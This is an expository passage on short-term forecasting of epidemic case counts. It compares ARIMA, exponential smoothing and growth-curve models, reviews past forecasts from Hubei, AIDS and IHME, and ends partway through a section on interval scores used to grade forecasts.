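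Making an epidemic series stationary usually starts with taking logarithms. Infections multiply, and on the log scale growth at a constant percentage rate becomes a straight line. The noise, which tends to increase with the counts, also becomes more even. Zero has no logarithm, so *Forecasting influenza hospital admissions within English sub-regions using hierarchical generalised additive models* (Mellor, Christie and colleagues, 2023) added one to every count first. *Short-term forecasts of COVID-19 spread across Indian states until 1 May 2020* (2020) instead applied the square root, a milder transformation, to India's daily cases. The forecaster then reverses the transformation on the forecasts by exponentiating or squaring.

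Daily counts also tend to dip at weekends, when fewer people get tested and fewer offices report. One remedy is to add the counts up by week, which turns 56 data points into eight. Another is to subtract the value from seven days earlier. Banholzer and colleagues did this with log incidence in their six US states, using SARIMA(1,0,1)(0,1,0)$_7$. The seven-day difference in log incidence is the growth over a week, so their model predicts weekly growth from the previous day's weekly growth and forecast error.

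If a trend remains after differencing, the forecaster differences the series again. The right number of differences depends on whether the series records new or cumulative cases. Diaz Perez, Chinarro and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Growth Patterns of COVID-19 Cases*, fitted ARIMA(1,2,0) to Switzerland's cumulative cases. Differencing cumulative cases once gives daily new cases, so this is the same model as ARIMA(1,1,0) on daily new cases.

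Forecasters traditionally choose $p$ and $q$ by looking at two plots. The autocorrelation function shows how strongly the series correlates with itself one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on. The partial autocorrelation function shows the same thing after removing the influence of the steps in between. The partial autocorrelations drop to about zero after lag $p$ if the model has only autoregressive terms, and the autocorrelations drop to about zero after lag $q$ if it has only moving-average terms. Software now often chooses $p$ and $q$ by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the lowest AIC (Akaike information criterion), a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for more parameters.

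AIC is hard to use for the more important choices, whether to take logs and how to difference the series, because both change the data and AIC values are comparable only between models of the same data. AIC can be used to choose the other orders, but these may not matter much. Banholzer and colleagues tried various non-seasonal orders for their SARIMA model, all with logs and the seven-day difference, and found little effect on overall accuracy.

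Fitting then means finding the coefficients that minimize the errors or make the data most likely. The series has no fixed minimum length, but StatsRef's *ARMA and ARIMA (Box-Jenkins) models* advises 50 or more time periods for complex models. The health department has only four periods. A least-squares fit of ARIMA(1,1,0) without a constant to its raw counts gives $\phi = 2$, because each increase is twice the one before. Fitting the same model to the logs gives $\phi = 1$. Either value means that cases double forever, and standard software usually rules both out by requiring a coefficient below 1. The department would have to take a coefficient from earlier waves, which the worked forecasts below assume is 0.5.

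Finally, the forecaster checks whether the errors still contain a pattern. The Ljung-Box test combines their autocorrelations $r_k$ at lags 1 to $m$, from $n$ observations, into one number:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

A large $Q$ means the model has missed something predictable. The forecasters for India first considered ARIMA(1,1,1), compared it with alternatives, and chose ARIMA(1,1,2), which passed this test. Passing shows that the model has captured the linear pattern in the past data, but doesn't show whether the pattern will continue.

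A close fit is also easy to overrate. Diaz Perez and colleagues report that their ARIMA models explained more than 99.9% of the variation in cumulative cases in Austria, Israel and Switzerland, and call the forecasts excellent, but they calculated these figures on the same data they used to fit the models. Almost any smooth curve fits a running total closely, because each day's total is nearly the same as the previous day's. *Forecasting COVID-19 Confirmed Cases Using Empirical Data Analysis in Korea* found that the best-fitting ARIMA models for South Korea did not give the best forecasts.

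### Close relatives of ARIMA

*Simple exponential smoothing* keeps a running estimate of the current level, $\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}$, and forecasts that level for every future week. It is equivalent to ARIMA(0,1,1) with $\theta = \alpha - 1$, so the moving-average example above is also exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 0.6$.

*Holt's method* adds a trend $b_t$ with its own smoothing parameter $\delta$:

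$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1}), \quad b_t = \delta(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\delta)b_{t-1}.$$

The forecast for $h$ weeks after the last week of data, $n$, is $\ell_n + h b_n$, which is a straight line in $h$. A *damped* version shrinks the trend by a constant factor each week, so the forecast levels off. *Damped trend exponential smoothing* interprets that factor as a measure of how persistent the trend is.

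The *random walk with drift* starts from the last count and adds the average past change each week. If the average covers the whole series, it depends only on the first and last counts, because the counts between them cancel out. Karami and colleagues instead average over at most the last seven daily changes, which lets the drift respond sooner to a change in trend.

Exponential smoothing has regularly beaten ARIMA in large forecasting competitions, according to *ARIMA models*, even though ARIMA includes the additive forms of exponential smoothing as special cases. A more flexible model also has more ways to fit noise, which is a particular danger with a short series.

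### Six forecasts from four counts

The table shows forecasts from the health department's last count, 800. Both ARIMA forecasts use a coefficient of 0.5 and no constant. The smoothing parameters are all 1, so the level and trend follow the latest counts exactly.

| Model | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 | Week 8 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 | stays at 800 |
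| ARIMA(1,1,0), raw counts | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,150 | 1,175 | levels off at 1,200 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), logs | 1,131 | 1,345 | 1,467 | 1,532 | levels off at 1,600 |
| Random walk with drift, raw counts | 1,033 | 1,267 | 1,500 | 1,733 | adds 233 a week |
| Holt's method, raw counts | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,400 | adds 400 a week |
| Random walk with drift, logs | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 12,800 | doubles every week |

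The last increase was 400 cases, so the ARIMA model fitted to raw counts forecasts increases of 200, 100, 50 and 25. Damped Holt with a factor of 0.5 gives the same numbers. When the model is fitted to logs, the growth rate halves each week instead. Cases last grew by a factor of 2, so they next grow by factors of $2^{1/2}$, $2^{1/4}$, $2^{1/8}$ and $2^{1/16}$, which multiply to just under 2. Fitted to square roots, the same model would forecast about 1,300 cases in week 8.

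Adding a constant changes the forecast even more. If the department adds a constant of 0.35 (half of $\ln 2$) to the log version, the growth rate no longer fades and the forecast for week 8 is 12,800. R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* explains that a constant in a differenced model is equivalent to a polynomial trend. When the series is differenced once, that trend is a straight line, which on the log scale means exponential growth. Forecasts of 1,175, 1,532 and 12,800 can therefore all come from an ARIMA(1,1,0) model. A paper that reports only the orders, or a forecaster who says only "we used ARIMA", leaves out the choices that determine the forecast.

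Four counts are too few to tell which row is right. Logs are easier to justify early in a wave, when infections multiply. Whether to let the growth fade is a judgement about the coming weeks. In *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) chose exponential smoothing with a multiplicative trend, the counterpart of drift on logs, even where an additive trend had the better information criterion. They explained that they considered it safer to forecast too many cases than too few.

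### Late at the peak, then quick to correct

None of these models puts an upper limit on its forecasts. For the earlier example of a city of one million people, the model in the last row of the table would forecast 1.6 million new cases a week by week 15. The raw versions can also forecast negative case counts when cases fall steeply after a peak. Karami and colleagues set these negative forecasts to zero.

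With one autoregressive coefficient between 0 and 1 and no constant, an ARIMA(1,1,0) forecast always continues in the direction of the last change, in steps that shrink each week, so it can't predict a peak while counts are still rising. Suppose the department goes on to report 1,400, 1,600 and 1,300 cases in weeks 5 to 7. After week 6, the raw model forecasts 1,700 for week 7, which is 400 too many. After week 7, the single fall in counts reverses the forecast, to 1,150 for week 8 and a further decline towards 1,000. The same delay occurs at the start of a wave, when the model forecasts a continued decline until counts rise. Slow reporting lengthens the delay in both cases.

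Adding autoregressive terms can produce a forecast that rises and then falls, but the timing of the peak is based on earlier rises and falls in the series, which may have had other causes.

The drift model can take far longer to correct. After week 7, the average weekly growth since week 1 is still 53%, so a random walk with drift, fitted to the logged counts for the whole series, forecasts about 2,000 cases for week 8. The estimated drift would stay positive until weekly cases fell below 100, their week 1 level. Estimating the drift over a shorter window fixes this but makes the forecast more sensitive to a single unusual count.

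Real forecasts show the same delay. In Arizona, Banholzer and colleagues' SARIMA model missed the January 2021 peak even one week ahead, and the observed count fell outside its 95% interval. Two weeks ahead, most of their models, including mechanistic ones, forecast too high a peak and did not predict the decline.

Petropoulos and Makridakis published forecasts of the world's cumulative COVID-19 cases during the pandemic, updating them every ten days. At the end of January 2020, with only ten data points, they forecast 209,000 cases by 10 February. The actual total was just under 43,000, so the forecast was 388% too high. They suggest that control measures in China may have slowed the spread, and that the official counts may have missed cases. Ten days later, the model's next forecast reflected the slower growth and was only 7.7% too high. Then the outbreaks in South Korea, Iran and Italy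 grew rapidly, and the next two forecasts were too low by 6.2% and 12.1%.

These last percentages look small because most of the cases in each total had already occurred by the forecast date. Each shortfall was around 40% of the new cases in its ten-day period. The model corrected quickly after the first turning point, then missed the second in the opposite direction.

### Intervals from a calm period

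An ARIMA interval comes from the size of past errors. If those errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the forecast error $k$ steps ahead, in the notation of Lancaster University, is

$$V_k = \sigma^2\left(1 + \psi_1^2 + \cdots + \psi_{k-1}^2\right),$$

where $\psi_j$ measures how much of an error still affects the series $j$ steps later. In a random walk every error has a permanent effect, so each $\psi_j$ is 1 and the interval widens with the square root of $k$. With normally distributed errors, a 95% interval extends $1.96\sqrt{V_k}$ either side of the forecast.

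Suppose the department had reported about 100 cases a week for a year before the outbreak, and weekly changes had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log scale, or about 10%. In week 1, a log random walk without drift gives a 95% interval of 82 to 122 cases for week 2 and 71 to 140 for week 4. The actual counts are 200 and 800. The doubling in week 2 is nearly seven standard deviations from the forecast, so it has almost no probability under the model.

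Refitting helps only slowly, because the calm weeks outnumber the new ones. With 50 calm changes and three doublings in the data, the estimate of $\sigma$ rises to 0.19. The interval for week 5 is then about 550 to 1,160, which still excludes another doubling. If the calm weeks are dropped, a log random walk with drift fits the three doublings perfectly, so its errors are all zero and the interval for week 8 has zero width, at 12,800. Real counts never grow this regularly, but a few weeks of smooth growth can still make an interval far too narrow.

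Prediction intervals from time-series models are often too narrow, even outside epidemics. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* describes tests in which 95% intervals from exponential smoothing covered only 71% to 87% of outcomes. The standard formula accounts for random errors but not for uncertainty about the coefficients or the choice of model. It also assumes that the process generating the data will stay the same, an assumption that fails at a turning point.

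Some forecasters base their intervals on recent errors or on a fixed noise level. One of the simple reference forecasts in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* continues the ratio between the last two counts and takes its uncertainty from the five preceding observations. Its intervals adapt within weeks, but at the very start of a wave those five observations come from the calm period before it. Karami and colleagues add 20% noise to the counts regardless of recent variability. For a forecast that repeats the last count, this gives an interval of roughly 39% either side, which is wide enough for an ordinary week but does not widen at longer horizons.

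### What past seasons add

A yearly SARIMA can forecast a peak before counts start to fall, because last year's counts contain one. On the log scale with weekly data, a simple version is

$$y_t = y_{t-52} + \phi\,(y_{t-1} - y_{t-53}) + e_t.$$

The model forecasts each week's count by taking the count for the same week last year and scaling it by how this year compares so far. Suppose this week's count is 800, twice the count for the same week last year, and last year's wave peaked three weeks later at 1,500. With $\phi = 0.8$, the factor of 2 shrinks to 1.43 over three weeks, so the model forecasts a peak of about 2,140 three weeks from now, followed by a decline.

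This works well for a disease with a regular season. *Empirical Evaluation of Alternative Time-Series Models for COVID-19 Forecasting in Saudi Arabia* describes how researchers fitted ARIMA and SARIMA models to monthly influenza incidence in four Chinese provinces from 2004 to 2011 to predict 2012. But the formula compares only the heights of the two curves, so an early season looks like a large one. If this year's wave starts a month early, its counts may be several times last year's for the same week. The model then forecasts a very high peak at last year's date, by which time the real peak may already have passed.

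A new pathogen has no previous season, so the only cycle an ARIMA model can fit is the weekly one. Familiar diseases can also lack recent seasonal data. England had little influenza in the winters of 2020–21 and 2021–22, probably because of the measures against COVID-19, and the daily hospital data that Mellor and colleagues used began only in December 2021. For the 2022–23 season, their ARIMA models used the last nine weeks of admissions to forecast the next two and included only a weekly cycle.

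## Fitting a growth curve

Unlike an ARIMA forecast, a growth curve has an upper limit, a final total that cumulative cases approach but never pass, so every wave it describes must end. Fitting one requires only past counts, as with ARIMA, but early counts contain very little information about the final total. The health department has recorded 1,500 cases so far. Curves with final totals of 20,000 and 200,000 fit those cases about equally well, yet their forecasts for week 8 differ threefold.

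### Four S-shaped curves

Let $C$ be the cumulative number of reported cases. The logistic curve follows

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = rC\left(1 - \frac{C}{K}\right),$$

where $r$ is the early growth rate and $K$ is the final total. While $C$ is far below $K$, the bracket is close to 1 and cases grow exponentially. As $C$ approaches $K$, growth stops. If $C_0$ is the total today, the solution is

$$C(t) = \frac{K}{1 + A e^{-rt}}, \quad A = \frac{K - C_0}{C_0}.$$

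Incidence is $dC/dt$, the right-hand side of the first equation. Its derivative with respect to $C$ is $r(1 - 2C/K)$, which is positive while $C$ is below $K/2$ and negative above it. Since $C$ only increases, incidence rises until $C$ reaches half of the final total, then falls. Peak incidence is $rK/4$. The wave is symmetric, with incidence falling as fast as it rose.

The other common curves relax that symmetry. In the table, the last column comes from the same calculation.

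| Curve | $dC/dt$ | Role of the extra parameter | Share of $K$ reached at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $rC(1 - C/K)$ | none | 50% |
| Gompertz | $rCe^{-bt}$ | $b$ sets how fast growth fades | 37% |
| Richards | $rC[1 - (C/K)^{\alpha}]$ | $\alpha$ sets how late growth slows | 44% if $\alpha = 0.5$, 58% if $\alpha = 2$ |
| Generalized logistic | $rC^{p}(1 - C/K)$ | $p$ below 1 makes early growth slower than exponential | 40% if $p = 2/3$ |

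The Gompertz equation doesn't include the final size $K$ explicitly, but implies $K = C_0 e^{r/b}$. Nearly two-thirds of its cases come after the peak, so it suits a wave that rises quickly and declines slowly. The Richards curve is the logistic when $\alpha = 1$. With a smaller $\alpha$, it starts slowing earlier and has a longer tail. With a larger $\alpha$, it grows almost exponentially until it is close to $K$, then stops abruptly. The generalized logistic is the logistic when $p = 1$ and gives a constant number of new cases at the start when $p = 0$. For $p$ between 0 and 1, cumulative cases at first grow roughly as a power of time, such as the cube of time when $p = 2/3$.

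Karami and colleagues also multiply the right-hand sides of the last three equations by the reporting rate $\rho$, which only rescales $r$ and doesn't affect the forecast.

### The final total before the peak

Dividing the logistic equation by $C$ gives the growth rate of cumulative cases,

$$\frac{1}{C}\frac{dC}{dt} = r\left(1 - \frac{C}{K}\right).$$

The growth rate plotted against $C$ is a straight line that starts at $r$ and reaches zero at $K$. Estimating $K$ means extending the line to zero, but early in a wave all the data points are at its left end. With $r = 0.693$ a week and 1,500 cases so far, the growth rate is 0.64 if $K$ is 20,000 and 0.69 if $K$ is 200,000. Ordinary reporting noise can easily hide that difference.

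The next table compares the two curves with the department's counts. Both curves have a weekly growth rate of 0.693 and a cumulative total of 1,500 at the end of week 4.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | | | | |
| $K$ = 20,000 | 100 | 197 | 382 | 721 | 1,291 | 2,107 | 2,971 | 3,425 |
| $K$ = 200,000 | 94 | 188 | 376 | 747 | 1,478 | 2,890 | 5,533 | 10,172 |

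Both curves are within 10% of all four counts, and small changes to the growth rate and starting total would bring them within 3%. But the smaller wave peaks in week 8, while the larger one peaks around the end of week 11 at nearly ten times the height.

Two more weeks of reasonably accurate counts would distinguish these two curves, but distinguishing a final total of 200,000 from one of 2 million would take about another three weeks of doubling. At every stage of exponential growth, the data can rule out final totals close to the current total but cannot rule out much larger ones.

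The Gompertz curve is even more sensitive, because the final total $K$ depends exponentially on $r/b$. If the department's growth rate $r$ is now 0.693 a week and declines at a rate of $b = 0.2$ a week, the final total is 48,000, but if $b$ is 0.1, it is about 1.5 million.

One way around the problem is to borrow information from places where the wave is further along. This helps when a region turns out to be typical, which forecasters cannot check at the time. Kriston fitted logistic-type curves to 251 countries and regions together, assuming that their parameters were similar but not identical. The forecasts, made on 29 March 2020, used a median of 25 days of data per region. Errors in opposite directions largely cancelled, so the median error stayed below 20% even two months ahead. The average absolute error was 109% at two weeks and 425% at two months. Cumulative cases in India two months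 later were almost 50 times the forecast, while the forecast for Austria was four times too high. Errors tended to be smaller in regions with more data and more growth behind them.

$K$ can also change during an outbreak. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* fitted logistic curves to cumulative Ebola cases in Liberia in 2014. By late October, the fits indicated that exponential growth was over, and the predictions agreed well with the latest reports. Earlier predictions had been more variable. The paper argues that forecasters should treat the effective number of susceptible people as changing, because people react to an outbreak. A low $K$ may therefore reflect how people have responded so far, and it can rise if they stop responding.

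### Slow declines and second waves

The estimate of $K$ improves sharply around the inflection of the cumulative curve. By then the growth rate has fallen to half its initial value, so the data cover half of the straight line instead of its first few percent. For a logistic curve, a simpler estimate is twice the cumulative count on the day incidence peaks. This works only if the forecaster has identified the real peak. Reporting delays over a holiday can look like a peak, and doubling the count then gives a final total that is far too low.

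Even when a logistic curve has the right peak, it assumes that cases will fall as quickly as they rose. Suppose the department's wave follows the smaller curve up to week 8, with 3,425 new cases that week and about 11,300 in total. The logistic forecast then falls to about 840 cases in week 12. If cases fall by only 10% a week because people relax their precautions as the danger recedes, week 12 has about 2,250 cases and the total passes the curve's maximum of 20,000. Refitting raises $K$ each week, but each new curve still declines too soon.

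An asymmetric curve can help, but the forecaster has to know which kind of asymmetry to expect. In *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19*, Gitto, Di Mauro and colleagues (2021) made 14-day forecasts of net intensive care admissions in Italy on four dates between 16 and 22 March 2020. Net admissions grew fastest between 17 and 21 March. The logistic curve forecast too few patients. The Gompertz curve did well on 16 March but forecast too many on the later dates. Harvey's more flexible curve, which relates the logarithm of each day's increase to the logarithm of the previous total and to time, did best. Its average error over 14 days was 7.6% of the cumulative number, which looks smaller than the error in new admissions would, as with the global forecasts by Petropoulos and Makridakis.

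Each of the four curves has a single peak, so no choice of $\alpha$, $b$ or $p$ gives a second wave. Sub-epidemic models allow for more waves by adding several curves together. In the usual version, each sub-epidemic follows a generalized logistic curve with its own final size, and the next one starts when the previous one's cumulative count passes a threshold. The sizes $K_1, K_2, \ldots$ shrink at a rate that the forecaster estimates. Overlapping curves can produce a long plateau or several peaks, which may represent an outbreak moving between cities or social groups.

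This flexibility makes past data easy to fit. *An ensemble n-sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic trajectories* applied such models to daily US COVID-19 deaths in 98 successive weekly fits, from April 2020 to February 2022. On average, the 95% intervals covered 97% of the data used for fitting. In the preprint of the same study, the top-ranked model's intervals covered 87% of daily death counts in 10-day forecasts and 82% in 30-day forecasts, far better than the ARIMA models tested alongside it. A sub-epidemic model can continue a sequence of waves that has already started, but it does not include information about new variants or rule changes that might start the next wave.

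### Why running totals look too certain

Forecasters often fit growth curves directly to cumulative counts, since the equations describe $C$ and the cumulative counts are smooth. This smoothness is misleading because each week's error carries into every later total. If a laboratory mistakenly reports 50 extra cases in week 2, the totals for weeks 2, 3 and 4 are all 50 too high. Ordinary least squares treats the errors in these totals as independent, so it counts one mistake as three separate errors. If weekly errors are independent and similar in size, the errors in the totals for weeks 9 and 10 have a correlation of 0.95.

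*Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and fitted an SEIR compartment model to the weekly counts and, separately, to the cumulative counts. Both fits estimated $R_0$ fairly accurately on average. But the fits to cumulative counts greatly underestimated the noise, and their 99% confidence intervals contained the true $R_0$ only about 25% of the time. The problem comes from the correlated errors in cumulative counts, so it applies equally to a logistic curve.

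Published estimates for the West African Ebola epidemic show the same pattern as the simulations. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared 16 country-level estimates of $R_0$. The median interval was about 85% narrower for the 11 models that used cumulative counts than for the five that used separate, typically weekly, counts. The models also differed in other ways, so the type of count may not explain the whole gap.

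King and colleagues conclude that forecasters should never fit models to cumulative data. Forecasters can instead fit the curve's weekly differences to the weekly counts, as in the compartment fit described earlier. This gives wider intervals that better reflect the real uncertainty, provided that the chosen curve is right. King and colleagues also point out that forecasts remain overconfident if the curve has no randomness in its growth. Every departure from the curve is then treated as measurement error, although in a real outbreak a chance cluster of infections this week leads to more infections next week. As a result, uncertainty grows too slowly as the forecast extends further ahead.

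### Farr's law and the AIDS epidemic

Farr's law, first stated in 1840, holds that epidemics rise and fall in a roughly symmetrical bell shape. If incidence $I_t$ follows a normal curve, the ratio between successive growth factors is constant:

$$\frac{I_{t+1}/I_t}{I_t/I_{t-1}} = k, \quad k < 1.$$

Growth therefore slows by the same proportion in every period, so a forecaster can extrapolate to a peak while cases are still rising. The department's counts have doubled each week, so their $k$ is 1 and the method gives no peak.

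In 1990, Bregman and Langmuir applied the law to AIDS in the United States. Annual cases had risen from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987, and the growth was slowing. With their value of $k$, 0.8647, the annual growth factor falls from 1.14 in 1988 to 0.98 in 1989 and 0.85 in 1990. They projected a peak of about 22,000 cases a year in late 1988, a fall to 921 cases by 1995, and about 200,000 cases in total.

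The United States had already reported 230,941 AIDS cases by the end of 1991, according to *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*. Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, found that incidence peaked later than projected and that the projection was a serious underestimate. A change in the diagnostic criteria raised the counts slightly but does not explain the error.

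Critics noticed almost immediately that the bell curve was based only on diagnoses, whose growth was slowing, and didn't account for existing infections. AIDS usually develops years after infection, so many future cases would occur in people who were already infected. A survey in the late 1980s had put the number of people living with HIV at five times the projected total of AIDS cases.

Other extrapolations from the early and mid-1980s did better over a shorter period. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* lists five approaches, including quadratic, cubic and logistic formulas, that gave between 185,000 and 324,000 cases through 1991, a wide range that contains the actual figure. The main error in the AIDS projection was inferring a peak and a rapid decline from six annual counts, all from years when cases were still rising.

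### Hubei in February 2020

Growth curves were more likely to forecast well in China, where the forecasts were made around the time of the peak. In *Real-time forecasts of the 2019-nCoV epidemic in China*, Roosa, Lee and colleagues (2020) issued forecasts daily from 5 to 9 February. They fitted a generalized logistic, a Richards curve and a sub-epidemic model to cumulative cases, separately for Hubei province and for the rest of the country. The series began on 22 January, so each fit used 15 to 19 data points. To obtain intervals, they refitted each model to 200 simulated versions of the data and generated 30 noisy forecasts from each fit.

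The forecasts settled down quickly. On 5 February, the sub-epidemic model gave much higher totals for Hubei than the other two, but from the next day its 10- and 15-day forecasts were broadly similar to theirs. The estimates of $K$ for Hubei were still falling on 9 February, while their intervals had become much narrower. The final set of forecasts was:

| | Reported by 9 February | Forecast for 14 February | Forecast for 24 February |
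|---|---|---|---|
| Hubei | 27,100 | 34,509–34,596 | 37,415–38,028 |
| Other provinces | 10,189 | 11,317–12,118 | 11,588–13,499 |

The ranges show the spread of the three models' average forecasts, not prediction intervals. Roosa and colleagues concluded that the epidemic had reached saturation in both areas and that containment was working.

The forecasts correctly predicted a decline, but the actual decline was slower. The forecasts for 24 February add up to between 49,003 and 51,527 cases. In the daily series from *Predicting the cumulative number of cases for the COVID-19 epidemic in China*, the mainland total had already reached 51,091 on 15 February, nine days earlier.

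The shape of the curve probably contributed. The estimate of $p$ for Hubei was 0.99, which makes the generalized logistic almost exactly symmetric, so the forecast had cases falling as steeply as they had risen. In the other provinces $p$ was 0.67, which means that new cases peak when the cumulative count reaches 40% of its final total and allows a longer decline.

The official total rose even further above the forecast because Hubei changed how it counted cases, which no growth curve could have accounted for. On 12 February, it started to include patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test, adding more than 13,000 cases in one day. The figure of 51,091 excludes these patients. The close agreement between the three models did not reduce the risk of either problem, since all three used the same counts and assumed that control efforts would continue.

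### The IHME model

The best-known growth-curve forecasts came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. IHME released its model in late March 2020, and White House officials cited it at press conferences within days. The model forecast deaths rather than cases because IHME considered case counts, which depended on scarce tests, less reliable. It then used the death forecasts to estimate demand for hospital beds. The model's record is therefore evidence about fitting a fixed shape to an epidemic, but only indirect evidence about forecasting cases.

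The curve for the cumulative death rate was

$$D(t) = \frac{p}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\big(\alpha(t - \beta)\big)\right],$$

where $p$ is the final death rate, $\beta$ is the day on which daily deaths peak, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. The error function, erf, gives the accumulated area under a bell curve, so daily deaths rise and fall symmetrically as in Farr's law.

IHME had a reasonable motive for leaving out transmission. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains that most early compartment models projected millions of deaths in the United States and Europe unless governments intervened, and could not account for how people would respond. Fitting a curve to places where deaths had already levelled off included that response automatically, but very few places had reached that stage. In *Caution Warranted*, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020)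 pointed out that Hubei supplied the most complete curve, and that IHME's model assumed social distancing would work equally well everywhere and stay in force. They also warned of second waves once restrictions eased.

Estimates of the final total changed a great deal, as the logistic example would suggest. On 27 March, IHME projected 10,243 deaths for New York, and three days later it projected 15,546. By 4 May, with a revised model, it projected 32,132, well above the upper limits of both earlier ranges. The national projection fell before it rose. KQED reported that in late March it was 81,114 deaths over four months, with a range of 38,242 to 162,106. For much of April it was around 60,000, according to the news story *key coronavirus model now doubles projected death toll*.

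Several groups checked the forecasts against what happened. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared next-day forecasts with reported deaths in each state. On each of the four days from 30 March to 2 April, reported deaths fell outside the 95% interval in 51% to 76% of states. The errors changed direction from day to day. Deaths were below the interval in 47% of states on 30 March and above it in 51% on 31 March. Irregular reporting probably explains some of these swings, but a 95% interval for reported deaths should allow for it.

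In the April versions, coverage for next-day forecasts improved to between 74% and 100% of states, mainly because IHME widened the intervals. The central forecasts did not get more accurate. The problem with running totals probably contributed to the early overconfidence. Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024), in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, note that IHME fitted cumulative death rates with a method that required independent errors. A University of Texas team built an alternative that fitted daily deaths.

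The trouble with symmetry is clearest in New York. Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, examined IHME's forecasts of intensive care beds there. The forecasts for 1 April made between 25 and 31 March were much too high, and the true number lay outside their intervals even though these were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April, the forecasts were too low. In late April, the model projected that COVID-19 patients would need no intensive care beds by mid-May, but bed use was falling much more slowly than the curve.

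*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) defends IHME by arguing that the model gave a conditional projection, describing what would happen under certain assumptions, and that critics mistook it for a forecast. This is a fair defence of the projected totals for August, which assumed that restrictions would continue. It doesn't apply to the next-day intervals, since policy changes can have almost no effect on deaths within a day.

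On 4 May, IHME replaced its curve model with a hybrid that combined the curve with a compartment model. GeekWire's *COVID-19 death projection* noted that the United States had by then reported more than 68,000 deaths, while the projection issued a few days earlier was 72,433 by 4 August. The old model therefore implied fewer than 4,500 further deaths in three months. The hybrid projected 134,475 deaths, with a range of 95,092 to 242,890. IHME (2020) said that, unlike the curve alone, the hybrid could capture changes in mobility and social distancing and predict a resurgence if states relaxed their rules. The increase also reflected new assumptions, because 31 states expected to ease restrictions by 11 May.

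Adding transmission did not immediately fix the short-term forecasts. Marchant and colleagues found that the early May version's next-day intervals contained the actual death count in only 45% of states, and that it tended to overestimate daily deaths. For New York, Chin and colleagues found that 47% of daily deaths fell outside the intervals after the change, about the same as for the original model. On 29 May, IHME replaced the curve-fitting stage with a flexible spline relating cumulative deaths to cumulative cases, and kept the compartment model. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2020), who included IHME researchers, found in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* that the original curve's forecasts of peak timing eight weeks ahead had a median error of 27 days, slightly better than the 30 days for all the models compared.

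## Scoring forecasts near a turning point

The checks on IHME's model measured different things, such as how often its intervals contained the outcome and how many days early or late it put the peak. A forecast can do well on one measure and badly on another, especially just before a turning point. Suppose the health department has two forecasts for week 5. A model predicts 1,000 cases, with a 95% interval of 800 to 1,200. The baseline, a naive forecast that repeats the last count, predicts 800, with a 95% interval of 400 to 2,400. The department then reports 1,600 cases. The model correctly predicted a rise and came closer to the outcome, but the baseline scores better on the measure most evaluators use.

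### Point errors and coverage

The absolute error is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 600 cases for the model and 800 for the baseline. Evaluators average it over many forecasts, or they use the root mean squared error (RMSE). For forecasts $m_1, \ldots, m_M$ and outcomes $y_1, \ldots, y_M$,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(m_i - y_i)^2}.$$

Root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large misses more weight than mean absolute error does, because it squares each error before averaging. A model that is off by 100 cases in each of four weeks has a mean absolute error and an RMSE of 100. A model that is exactly right for three weeks and then misses the peak by 400 cases has the same mean absolute error, but its RMSE is 200.

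The error measure also affects which number a forecaster should report. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain that the median of a forecaster's distribution is the best forecast under absolute error and the mean is best under squared error. If cases have a 60% chance of staying at 800 and a 40% chance of doubling, the median is 800 and the mean is 1,120. In practice, the forecast and the error measure often don't match. For example, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) calculates RMSE from forecast medians.

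Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval, and a good 95% interval covers about 95% of them. A long-run average can hide failures at turning points. If a model's intervals contain every outcome in 40 calm weeks but only 75% of outcomes in 10 weeks near turning points, its overall coverage is still 95%.

Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues therefore checked coverage week by week. Their group includes the leaders of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a project that collected forecasts from many teams in one format before the outcomes were known. Outcomes across US states are highly correlated within a week, so one bad week may be bad luck. Their informal rule for publishing forecasts was that coverage of the 95% intervals should not stay below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. They also point out that very wide intervals can achieve good coverage, so coverage needs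 to be combined with a measure of precision.

### The interval score and WIS

The interval score measures width and misses together. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, it is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.05, so each case by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 40 points. The model's interval is 400 cases wide and the outcome fell 400 cases outside it, so its score is 400 + 40 × 400 = 16,400. The baseline's interval contained the outcome, so its score is its width, 2,000.

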